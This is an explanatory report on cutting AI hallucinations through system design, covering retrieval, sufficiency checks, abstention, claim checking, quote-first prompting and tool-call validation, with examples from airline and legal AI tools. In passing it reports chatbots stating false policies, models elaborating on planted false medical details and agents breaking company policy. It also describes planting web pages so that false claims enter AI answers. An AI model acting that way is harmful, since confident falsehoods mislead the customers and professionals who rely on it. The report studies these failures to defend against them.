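# Reducing AI hallucinations by system design: retrieval, abstention, claim checking and tool validation

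## What an unsupported answer is, and where a system can catch one

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact even though it is false or unsupported by the evidence the model was given. Even the newest language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, still hallucinate. One response is to train better models. This report covers another, which is to assume that errors will continue and build a system around the model that supplies evidence, lets the model decline to answer, checks what it has written and stops bad actions before they run.

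In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for a wrong answer from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly home, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded $650.88 in damages ($812.02 with interest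 and fees).

Air Canada never disclosed what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case is not a proven language-model hallucination, though it resembles one. The airline had published the correct rule, and the chatbot's reply linked to it, but apparently nothing checked the reply against the rule before a grieving customer read it.

A language model can make the same mistake because of how it generates text. It writes one small piece at a time, computing how probable each possible next piece is given the text so far, then picking one and adding it. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on an enormous body of text, and according to *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing*, that training optimises for likely sequences of words, not for truth. A 90-day refund window and a 30-day one would both read naturally on an airline's website, and the model does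 not look up the actual policy unless someone adds that step. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) traces further causes to each stage of a model's development and use, from skewed training data to the way it picks words when it answers. Common ways of scoring models make the problem worse by rewarding a guess over a blank answer.

### Supported is not the same as true

Checking an answer involves two separate questions, whether the system's evidence supports it and whether it is true. Suppose an airline's current rule is that nobody may claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and a customer asks about this.

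| The answer is | What the system found | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | The current fare page, which rules out claims after travel | You cannot claim after travelling |
| Supported but false | Last year's page, still on the server, which allowed 90 days | You have 90 days to claim |
| Unsupported but true | A page on which relatives qualify, with nothing about deadlines | You cannot claim after travelling |
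| Unsupported and false | The current fare page | You have 90 days to claim |

The unsupported but true answer is still a risk, even though the customer gets the right rule, because the model filled a gap from memory and the system cannot tell that from a lucky guess. If the airline had changed the rule last week, the same process would have produced the same confident sentence, which would now be wrong.

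A supported but false answer is harder to catch, because a program that compares the answer with its source will pass it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents four incidents of fabrication in a working AI system. In all four, the model had fluently continued the text it received, and the fault lay in the surrounding software, which had given it error logs, stale alerts and summaries without marking where they came from. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* covers more than a million prompts to nine leading models and reports that the models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes.

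Researchers use "hallucination" for all three of the bad rows, often without saying which they mean. The word first meant text unfaithful to a source and later came to include text that is untrue. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want a stricter usage, in which "I'm not sure, but maybe 90 days" does not count because it warns the reader to check. That seems right for an airline desk, where a hedged wrong answer leads the customer to check the fare page and a confident one leads them to pay without checking.

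Some related failures need different repairs. Stale information was once true. A model's training ends on some date, and *Novelty to necessity*, a paper for physicians, points out that without live search its answers include nothing later. Faulty reasoning starts from correct facts but makes a mistake in working from them. The Moffatt ruling contains a human example, since the two fares it lists add up to $1,640.36 but it then uses $1,630.36. For computer code, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it rests on. A wrong boundary in a real sorting algorithm can be repaired this way, so it is an ordinary error, but a call to a nonexistent software library can't, so it is a hallucination. Deliberate falsehood is different because it requires an intent to deceive. Some researchers prefer the clinical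 term "confabulation" for what models do because it implies no such intent.

These categories overlap. An outdated rule stated as current is false, so it also meets the broad definition of hallucination, and Lamba and colleagues include logical contradiction in their definition. The labels are still useful because each suggests a fix, such as a fresher source, a calculator or a check against the evidence.

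### One question on its way through

Take a customer who flew home from a funeral yesterday and asks an airline's assistant whether the bereavement fare is still available.

The system first searches the airline's fare rules and passes the best-matching passages to the model. This first control, retrieval, is meant to ground the answer in an identified page rather than in the model's training data. The system then decides whether the passages are sufficient. If they list the eligible relatives but don't cover deadlines, it should abstain, either by declining to answer or by bringing in a human agent. It can also abstain later, if the finished draft looks doubtful.

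Otherwise the model writes a draft. Suppose it reads, "You cannot claim the fare after travelling, but the airport taxes are refundable, and I have started that refund for you." This sentence contains three statements that can be right or wrong independently. Claim checking splits them into atomic claims and sends each one, with the passages, to a verifier, a second model or a program that judges whether the passages support the claim. The claim about the fare passes. Nothing in the passages concerns taxes, so the system cuts that claim or sends the draft back to the model.

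The remaining claim, "I have started that refund," is about an action. To start a refund, a model must issue a tool call, a structured request with fields such as a booking number and an amount, which ordinary software then carries out. Before the software runs the request, tool validation checks it against a schema, for example to confirm that it includes a booking number and that the amount is a number. Validation then checks the records to confirm that the booking exists, that it belongs to this customer, and that the refund is no larger than the fare paid. The software's result also shows whether the claim is true, so the system should wait for that result before sending the message.

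Most of these checks would miss an error that comes from last year's fare page. Retrieval finds the page, the passages look sufficient, and the verifier confirms that the answer matches them. Validating the refund request might still stop the error, but only if the booking system has the current rule.

### Asking the model nicely

It takes developers much less work to add a line to the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. Anthropic, which makes Claude, advises developers to give the model explicit permission to admit ignorance and to have it extract exact quotes from long documents before it starts a task. It warns that these techniques reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them.

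An instruction is more text for the model to continue from, so it makes some continuations less probable but rules none out. But a program that rejects every refund above the fare paid will do so whatever the model has written. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls enforcing rules through instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends against it wherever a hard mechanism is available.

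Prompting a model to be cautious can reduce hallucinations without eliminating them. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 300 invented, physician-validated patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They collected 5,400 outputs under three conditions and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabrication. Because the fabricated detail was in the model's input, this rate measures falsehood rather than departure from the input. The average rate was 66% with default settings and 44% with a cautionary prompt. For the best model, GPT-4o, the prompt reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word, gave no significant improvement.

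Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. It quotes a senior author as saying that the line cut errors "nearly in half", though the reduction for the average model was a third.

In Omar, Agbareia and colleagues' preprint *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. One mitigation prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a far larger drop than GPT-4o's. So prompting can work very well, though it didn't eliminate the errors. The prompt also warned of inaccurate information, which was the trap the experimenters had set, and a developer facing unknown errors can't describe them in advance. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review,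 classes the original experiment as not mimicking real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation.

The closest clinical test from 2026 measured obedience to unsafe instructions rather than hallucination. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that brief reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices across 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from 16.6% to 10.1%. In microbiology, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested permission to decline by asking 57 models about made-up bacterial species, with a prompt that expressly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models still invented a classification in 33.6% of cases. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for the small Llama 3.2 3B, so the permission worked far better for some models than for others.

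A finding by Kim and colleagues may explain part of this spread. In their re-evaluation of 14 published methods, mitigation worked far better on errors that some rewording of the question corrects than on errors that no rewording corrects. A prompt can bring out knowledge the model has, but it can't supply a fare rule that the model never saw.

Agents, meaning models that act through tools, show the same pattern when the instruction is a company rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), putting organisational rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, though the prompt lacked the facts about particular people and records that an agent would need to apply them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, a current model, broke policy in 98.5% of threat cases when it had no access to the policy, and in 14.77% when the policy was in its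 prompt. A separate guard model, trained to inspect each proposed tool call, reduced that to 8.22%. Most of the reduction came from including the policy in the prompt, so it is well worth including, but the guard was also a model and still missed some violations.

Compare a check that involves no judgement. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 open-weight models for code that could not exist, and the models fabricated it 54% of the time. The largest, with 671 billion parameters, did so on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Looking a package name up in the public registry settles the matter, whatever the size of the model. (A name in the registry may still be a trap, since attackers register names that models tend to invent.)

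### Counting the errors

No registry lists which sentences a fare page supports, so a system needs a verifier to check them. A verifier misses some errors and raises some false alarms, which are correct claims that it flags as wrong. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of real errors that it flags.

Dasu and colleagues compared their automatic judge, a Claude model, with human labels on 138 whole responses rather than single claims. The judge caught 42 of the 45 responses that humans had marked as hallucinations, a recall of 0.93. It also flagged 5 of the 52 responses that humans had marked correct, so 42 of its 47 flags were right, a precision of 0.89.

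Precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If the same judge, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, checks 1,000 responses of which 20 are hallucinations, it catches about 19 of them and wrongly flags about 94 of the 980 correct responses. Its precision drops to roughly 0.17 because there are many more correct responses to flag by mistake.

A model's reported hallucination rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* scored references that models supplied on neurocritical care. For GPT-5.3, the rate was 69% if any inaccuracy counted and 27% if only fabrications did. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object that a simple count gives the same weight to an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol, although the two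 would lead a clinician to act very differently.

The hallucination rate also depends on what you divide by. Suppose an assistant receives ten questions, declines two and answers eight, and each answer contains five claims, for a total of 40. Four claims are false, three of them in one answer and one in another. The hallucination rate is 4/40, or 10%, per claim and 2/8, or 25%, per answer. Some tests divide instead by the number of questions the system did not answer correctly. Here those are the two with false claims and the two it declined, so the rate is 2/4, or 50%. Published figures don't always make the denominator clear. *Novelty to necessity* cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% from an evaluation of 450 clinical consultations, which cannot be a share of consultations because 1.47% of 450 is 6.6, not a whole number.

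The last of the three rates can rise even when a system improves. Suppose the airline adds the missing pages and the assistant now correctly answers the two questions it used to decline. No customer is worse off. The rate per claim falls to 8% and the rate per answer to 20%, but the rate per question not answered correctly rises from 50% to 100%, because the only remaining failures are hallucinations. This last rate measures the share of failures that are hallucinations, so anyone quoting it should also give the number of failures.

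## Retrieval: supplying the evidence

Adding the missing fare pages helps an airline's assistant only if it can find the right page when a customer asks. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches first and then answers from the results.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Earlier systems had paired a language model with a searchable collection of text, but their developers had tested them only on questions whose answers could be copied from a passage. The new system wrote its own answers. The researchers split the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words and connected them to BART, a model with 400 million parameters (the internal numbers that training sets). On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions,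 the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieved text.

The researchers also asked people to compare 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* quiz clues, each with one clue written with retrieval and one by BART alone. The judges found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART version more factual in 7.1%. With retrieval, the developers could also update the system's information by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, without retraining the model.

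### Ranking passages for a question

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages, because a whole fare manual covers too many subjects to match any one question well. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists some systems that cut at the end of each sentence, others that cut every 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and others that slide a window along the text so that neighbouring passages overlap.

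An embedding model, usually much smaller than the one that writes the answer, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its training pushes texts about the same subject towards similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts that into a vector as well and looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

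cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The dot product q · d comes from multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

With three numbers per text instead of several hundred, you can do this by hand. Suppose the numbers measure how much a text concerns bereavement, making a claim, and the timing of travel. A customer's question, "Can I claim the bereavement fare after my flight?", gets the vector (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The vectors below are invented for illustration.

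| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot claim the bereavement fare after travelling. | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Send claims for delayed baggage within 21 days of your flight. | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0 + 3 + 8 = 11 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| The bereavement fare covers the death of a parent, child or sibling. | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

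The right passage wins, but the baggage rule comes second because it is also about claims and flights. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the dot product alone, without dividing by the lengths. On these numbers that would put the baggage rule first, simply because its vector is the longest. (Developers normally train an embedding model for whichever measure they plan to use, so a real system shouldn't go wrong this crudely.)

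Many systems run a keyword search alongside the vector search. Keyword search is good at finding exact strings such as a form number, which vectors tend to blur, but it misses a page that calls the discount "compassionate travel". Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe several ways to merge the two lists. One of them, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a passage 1/(ε + r) points for ranking r-th on a list, where ε is a small constant, and adds its points from both lists. They also tried adding related words from a dictionary database to the query, but dropped this because it helped only slightly and sometimes brought in irrelevant passages.

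The next step is reranking, in which a slower model reads the question together with each of the leading passages. It can then move the baggage rule down the list because that rule is about suitcases. Reading millions of passages this way would take far too long, so the system does the faster vector comparison first. After reranking, it places the best few passages in the prompt, next to the question.

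The formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true or what date it is from, so last year's rule, "Customers can claim the bereavement fare within 90 days of travelling," would get nearly the same vector as this year's and also score about 0.89.

### When the model runs the search

A single search works when some passage resembles the question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests built at Google that includes this question: which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out earliest? The answer is *Grave of the Vampire*. A page about that film may not mention *The Sopranos*, so its vector would be very different from the question's.

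Newer systems let the model write its own queries. The developer gives the model a description of a search tool, and the model issues a tool call containing a query such as "creator of The Sopranos". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input text. The model reads that David Chase created the series, searches for films he wrote, compares their release dates and answers. After each batch of results, it generates either another query or an answer. Searching ends whenever it generates an answer, so a model can stop too early or answer from memory without searching at all.

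In the FACTS search test, the 15 models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate but averaged only 3.4 searches, fewer than most of the other models, so a model that searches more doesn't necessarily answer better. Each extra search also takes time and gives the model more text to read.

### Where retrieval fails

Some of the best-documented failures come from legal research tools, which list the documents they retrieved. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compared what three of these tools retrieved with what they wrote: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

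Sometimes the collection doesn't contain the right passage. Because the search only ranks passages, it still returns the closest one it has. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. The researchers think the vectors matched on the word "judge" and the plaintiff's surname. A developer can set a minimum similarity score, but it isn't obvious how high to set it. The baggage rule above scored 0.73 even though it was no help, while the useful passage scored 0.89. For this reason, some systems test separately whether the evidence is sufficient.

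The right passage can also be in the collection but rank too low. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law. To find the right passage, the tool would have had to identify the legal issue before searching. A model that writes its own queries has a chance to do that.

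Splitting a document can separate a passage from context needed to understand it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as though it were in force, citing the decision in which the state's Supreme Court struck it down. The description came from the court's factual summary and analysis. The model probably received a passage from those sections that read like a statement of current law, without the ruling, but the researchers couldn't see which excerpts it received. Overlapping windows wouldn't help if the description and the ruling were pages apart. Small-to-big chunking might, since it searches small passages and then gives the model the larger section around each match, though the model then has more text to process.

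A retrieved passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Ask Practical Law AI was asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases and explained it as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The standard had been in force for thirty years, so the model had probably seen far more text applying it than text saying it had been abandoned. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may favor a rule that was common in its training data over what the search returns.

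The model's memory sometimes helps, though. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions whose answers appeared in none of the retrieved passages. A developer who wants to trace every answer to a page has to give up these correct but unsupported answers.

Finally, the passage itself may be wrong or outdated, or someone may have planted it. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning roughly that a court has no power to hear a late filing. The tool seems to have taken the claim from a retrieved 1996 bankruptcy decision that a 2004 Supreme Court ruling had probably made obsolete.

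Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. The researchers repeatedly found rules from overruled cases in its AI tool's answers, with no citation to those cases. They suspect that the tool wrote its text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any flagged case. If so, the filter made things worse, because it kept the false claim and removed the reader's best clue that the claim was wrong.

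Planted text is mainly a danger when the system searches the open web. Anyone can publish a page claiming that an airline pays bereavement refunds for a year, worded to match the questions customers are likely to ask. If the page is included in the prompt, the false claim has a good chance of appearing in the answer, as the fabricated details in Omar and colleagues' patient cases often did.

One defence is to search only a collection that the system's owner controls, but a smaller collection leaves more questions unanswered. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and 62% of its responses were incomplete.

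### Legal research tools against a general model

Magesh and colleagues tested the claims that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had made for retrieval. An executive at Thomson Reuters had said that it cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers put together 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the study. They took 40 word for word from a bar exam course and an existing set of legal test questions, and wrote or adapted the rest. Of the 202, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand.

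They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if it didn't address the question, or if it was correct but cited no sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

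All three tools hallucinated on a smaller share of questions than GPT-4, a general model that the researchers ran without search for comparison. This supports the case for retrieval, but less strongly than it seems to. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower largely because it often didn't answer, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate.

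Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Counting answers with at least one hallucination penalizes tools that write longer answers, though longer answers also give a lawyer more to check.

Poor retrieval accounted for only some of the hallucinations. It contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. One hallucination could have several causes. A better search engine would therefore help Lexis+ AI a good deal and Westlaw less. In one of Westlaw's errors, the model had a passage in which the company behind the online game *Second Life* said it would recognise players' intellectual property, but the model attributed the company's position to the court.

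Mala and colleagues give a similar example, in which three small models answered a question about the queen who launched the Danish royal yacht *Dannebrog*. Without retrieval, none of them identified Iceland as the other country where she had been queen. With retrieval, one answered correctly, but the other two still made claims that the passages did not support.

These figures describe products from early 2024. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them now, because the products have changed. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters tool. The tool was apparently used after August 2025. The case shows that errors from newer tools can still reach a court, but not how common they are.

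A later test looks better for legal tools, but it didn't include the same products. For *VLAIR* (2025), the AI evaluation company Vals AI took 200 research questions contributed by law firms and, in July 2025, put them to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and practising lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Counting only the questions each product answered, the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%.

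ChatGPT searched the web by default, so this compares legal databases with the open web and doesn't show how any of the products would have done without retrieval. The legal products scored six points higher on average than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid authorities, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information. On an overall score that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Vals attributes some of that gap to the lawyers' shorter answers, which may have left out points the graders were looking for.

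The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed some of the difficulty that had caused errors in the tools' 2024 answers. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of 14 points, though ChatGPT's did not.

The bigger weakness is who took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test and then withheld its results from publication, which the terms allowed. A company with poor results has an incentive to do that, so the published scores probably overstate the industry's performance. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

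### News questions on the open web

News assistants search a harder collection, because the facts change daily and the web holds many versions of the same story. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs.

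AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

An answer can be entirely true and still count toward the 45% because it lacks a source, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, though it includes outdated information as well as invented details. Assistants can also invent sources and links, which the BBC/EBU toolkit published alongside the study lists among the failures. A reader may take a link under an answer as proof that the assistant looked something up.

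The broadcasters report some improvement since an earlier study that the BBC ran alone, but the EBU cautions against comparing the results directly because the earlier study covered only one publisher. Neither study tested the assistants with search switched off, so they can't show how much search improved the answers.

### Answering from memory and answering with search

The FACTS suite tests these abilities separately. For its memory test, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, keeping only those that five open-weight models had all failed to answer without search. For the search test, they used 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps, and gave every model the same search engine. These are the results for five of the 15 models in December 2025. The share of wrong answers is the share of questions that a model neither answered correctly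 nor declined.

| Model | Correct, memory test | Correct, search test | Wrong, search test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 23.5% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores with and without search doesn't measure how much search helped. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 43 points higher on the search test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on both. The researchers also removed any search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, so a model without search would presumably have done badly on the remaining questions.

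The last column matters most for hallucination, which here means false answers. Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct answers than Claude 4.5 Opus but also more wrong ones, because Claude declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini only 4.4%. Google built both tests and graded them with Gemini models. For the memory test, the researchers checked the grading against a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the rankings held.

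Measuring the effect of search requires asking the same questions with and without it, and the paper includes one such comparison. The largest group of search questions replaces a name with a description, for example by asking for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon's. When the researchers were assembling that group, the Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it, a modest gain that still left most questions without a correct answer. Those models are older than the ones in the table, and the questions are harder than most of what people ask, so the eight-point gain is not a general estimate of how much search helps.

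Another part of the suite removes the search step. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that the document can satisfy, and an instruction to use only that document. An automated judge then checks whether the response stays within the document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, which led both the memory test and the search test, scored 69.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. A better search engine would not have raised any of these scores, because the prompt already contained the document the model needed.

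## Evidence before answer: sufficiency, quotation and citation

A model given the right document may still depart from it. In an ordinary retrieval system, the model writes an answer whether or not the retrieved passages help. A stricter design lets the system assert something only if it already has adequate text to support it.

Enforcing the rule takes three tests. Before the model writes an answer, the system can check whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. Afterwards, it can check whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the answer. An invented court case fails the existence test. If a customer asks about deadlines, a page listing eligible relatives fails the sufficiency test, even though the page is real and the assistant may quote it accurately. The chatbot's reply in the Moffatt case would have failed only the support test, because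 the page it linked to was real but contradicted the reply.

### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. "Plausible" here means the right kind of answer, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. A system can apply this definition to a live question because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

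A text can be on topic without containing enough information to answer the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A text saying that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

Evidence can be sufficient without being true, so last year's fare page can pass a sufficiency check. If the search returns both last year's page and this year's, they contradict each other, and the evidence is insufficient unless their dates show which one applies.

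To label cases in bulk, the researchers used a language model as an automatic rater. Given the question, the passages, instructions and one worked example, it classified the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater on 115 deliberately difficult cases that they had labelled by hand, and it matched 93% of their labels. Its eight or so errors were split evenly between calling sufficient evidence insufficient and the reverse. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched 81% of the labels, but a live system couldn't run that check because it doesn't have the correct answer.

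A cheaper rater, FLAMe, reached 88%. It could read only 1,600 tokens at a time, so the researchers cut the text into pieces and counted the evidence as sufficient if any one piece was. This method can miss cases where the answer depends on facts from two pieces.

The evidence is often insufficient. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, the rater judged the evidence insufficient in 55.4% of cases, even though the dataset supplies 20 passages with each question. Raising the text limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference.

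Retrieval made models decline fewer questions, although a model with insufficient evidence should decline more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Accuracy rose overall, so some of the extra answers were right. But when the evidence was insufficient, the models still gave many false answers instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may raise a model's confidence.

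Declining whenever the rater finds the evidence insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the models answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the passages contained part of the chain of facts needed and the model filled in the rest from memory. Often the model could answer from its training alone. A quiz app's developers would want to keep those answers, but an airline that has to trace every answer to a page would give them up.

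Joren and colleagues tried a compromise that combines the rater's label with the model's confidence in its own answer. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, turns the two into an estimated risk that the answer is wrong:

z = a + b × s + c × p

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here s is 1 if the evidence is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and p is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. A program fits the weights a, b and c to earlier questions with known answers. The system declines to answer when the risk exceeds a threshold the developer sets.

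If the weights are a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = −3 (invented for illustration) and the evidence is insufficient, an answer the model rates at 90% gets a risk of 0.33, and one it rates at 50% gets 0.62. A threshold of 0.35 allows the first answer and blocks the second, whereas the simple rule would block both.

Joren and colleagues compared this with using confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by over 5% when it answered about 70% of the set. For the smaller Gemma 27B, accuracy rose by over 10% at the most cautious settings. On Musique, the sufficiency label got a weight of zero for Gemma, so it added nothing. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and its own confidence already identified most of the predictable errors.

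The models in this study date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. A more lasting problem is that the models also gave wrong answers when the evidence was sufficient, and usually did so more often than they declined to answer. Sometimes the passages contained every fact the model needed, but it failed to combine them. A sufficiency test can't catch such errors because it runs before there is an answer to check.

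### Quoting first and answering second

A system can keep a model's answer tied to the evidence by making the model copy out the relevant sentences first. In Anthropic's sample prompt for reviewing a privacy policy, the model extracts exact quotes, then writes an analysis that cites them by number and relies on nothing else. If it finds no relevant quotes, it must say so in a fixed phrase, which software can easily detect.

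Another of Anthropic's sample prompts has the model draft a press release first and then look for a direct quote to support each claim. If the model can't find a quote, it removes the claim and leaves empty brackets in its place. Anthropic's guide includes no figures for how much either method helps.

Putting the quotes first plausibly helps because a model generates each word from the text before it. An answer that follows a quote has the relevant sentence directly above it instead of somewhere in a long document. When the answer comes first, the model has to select a quote to match what it has already written, and the quote may fit poorly.

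The model can still misquote, but an ordinary program can catch that with a text search that requires no judgement. The program keeps a copy of the retrieved text. It gives the text and the quote the same capitalisation and style of quotation marks, and replaces line breaks with single spaces. Then it searches the text for the quote as one unbroken string. If it finds the string, it records the document and position so that a reader can jump to the passage. If it doesn't, the system rejects the quote and any claim that depends on it.

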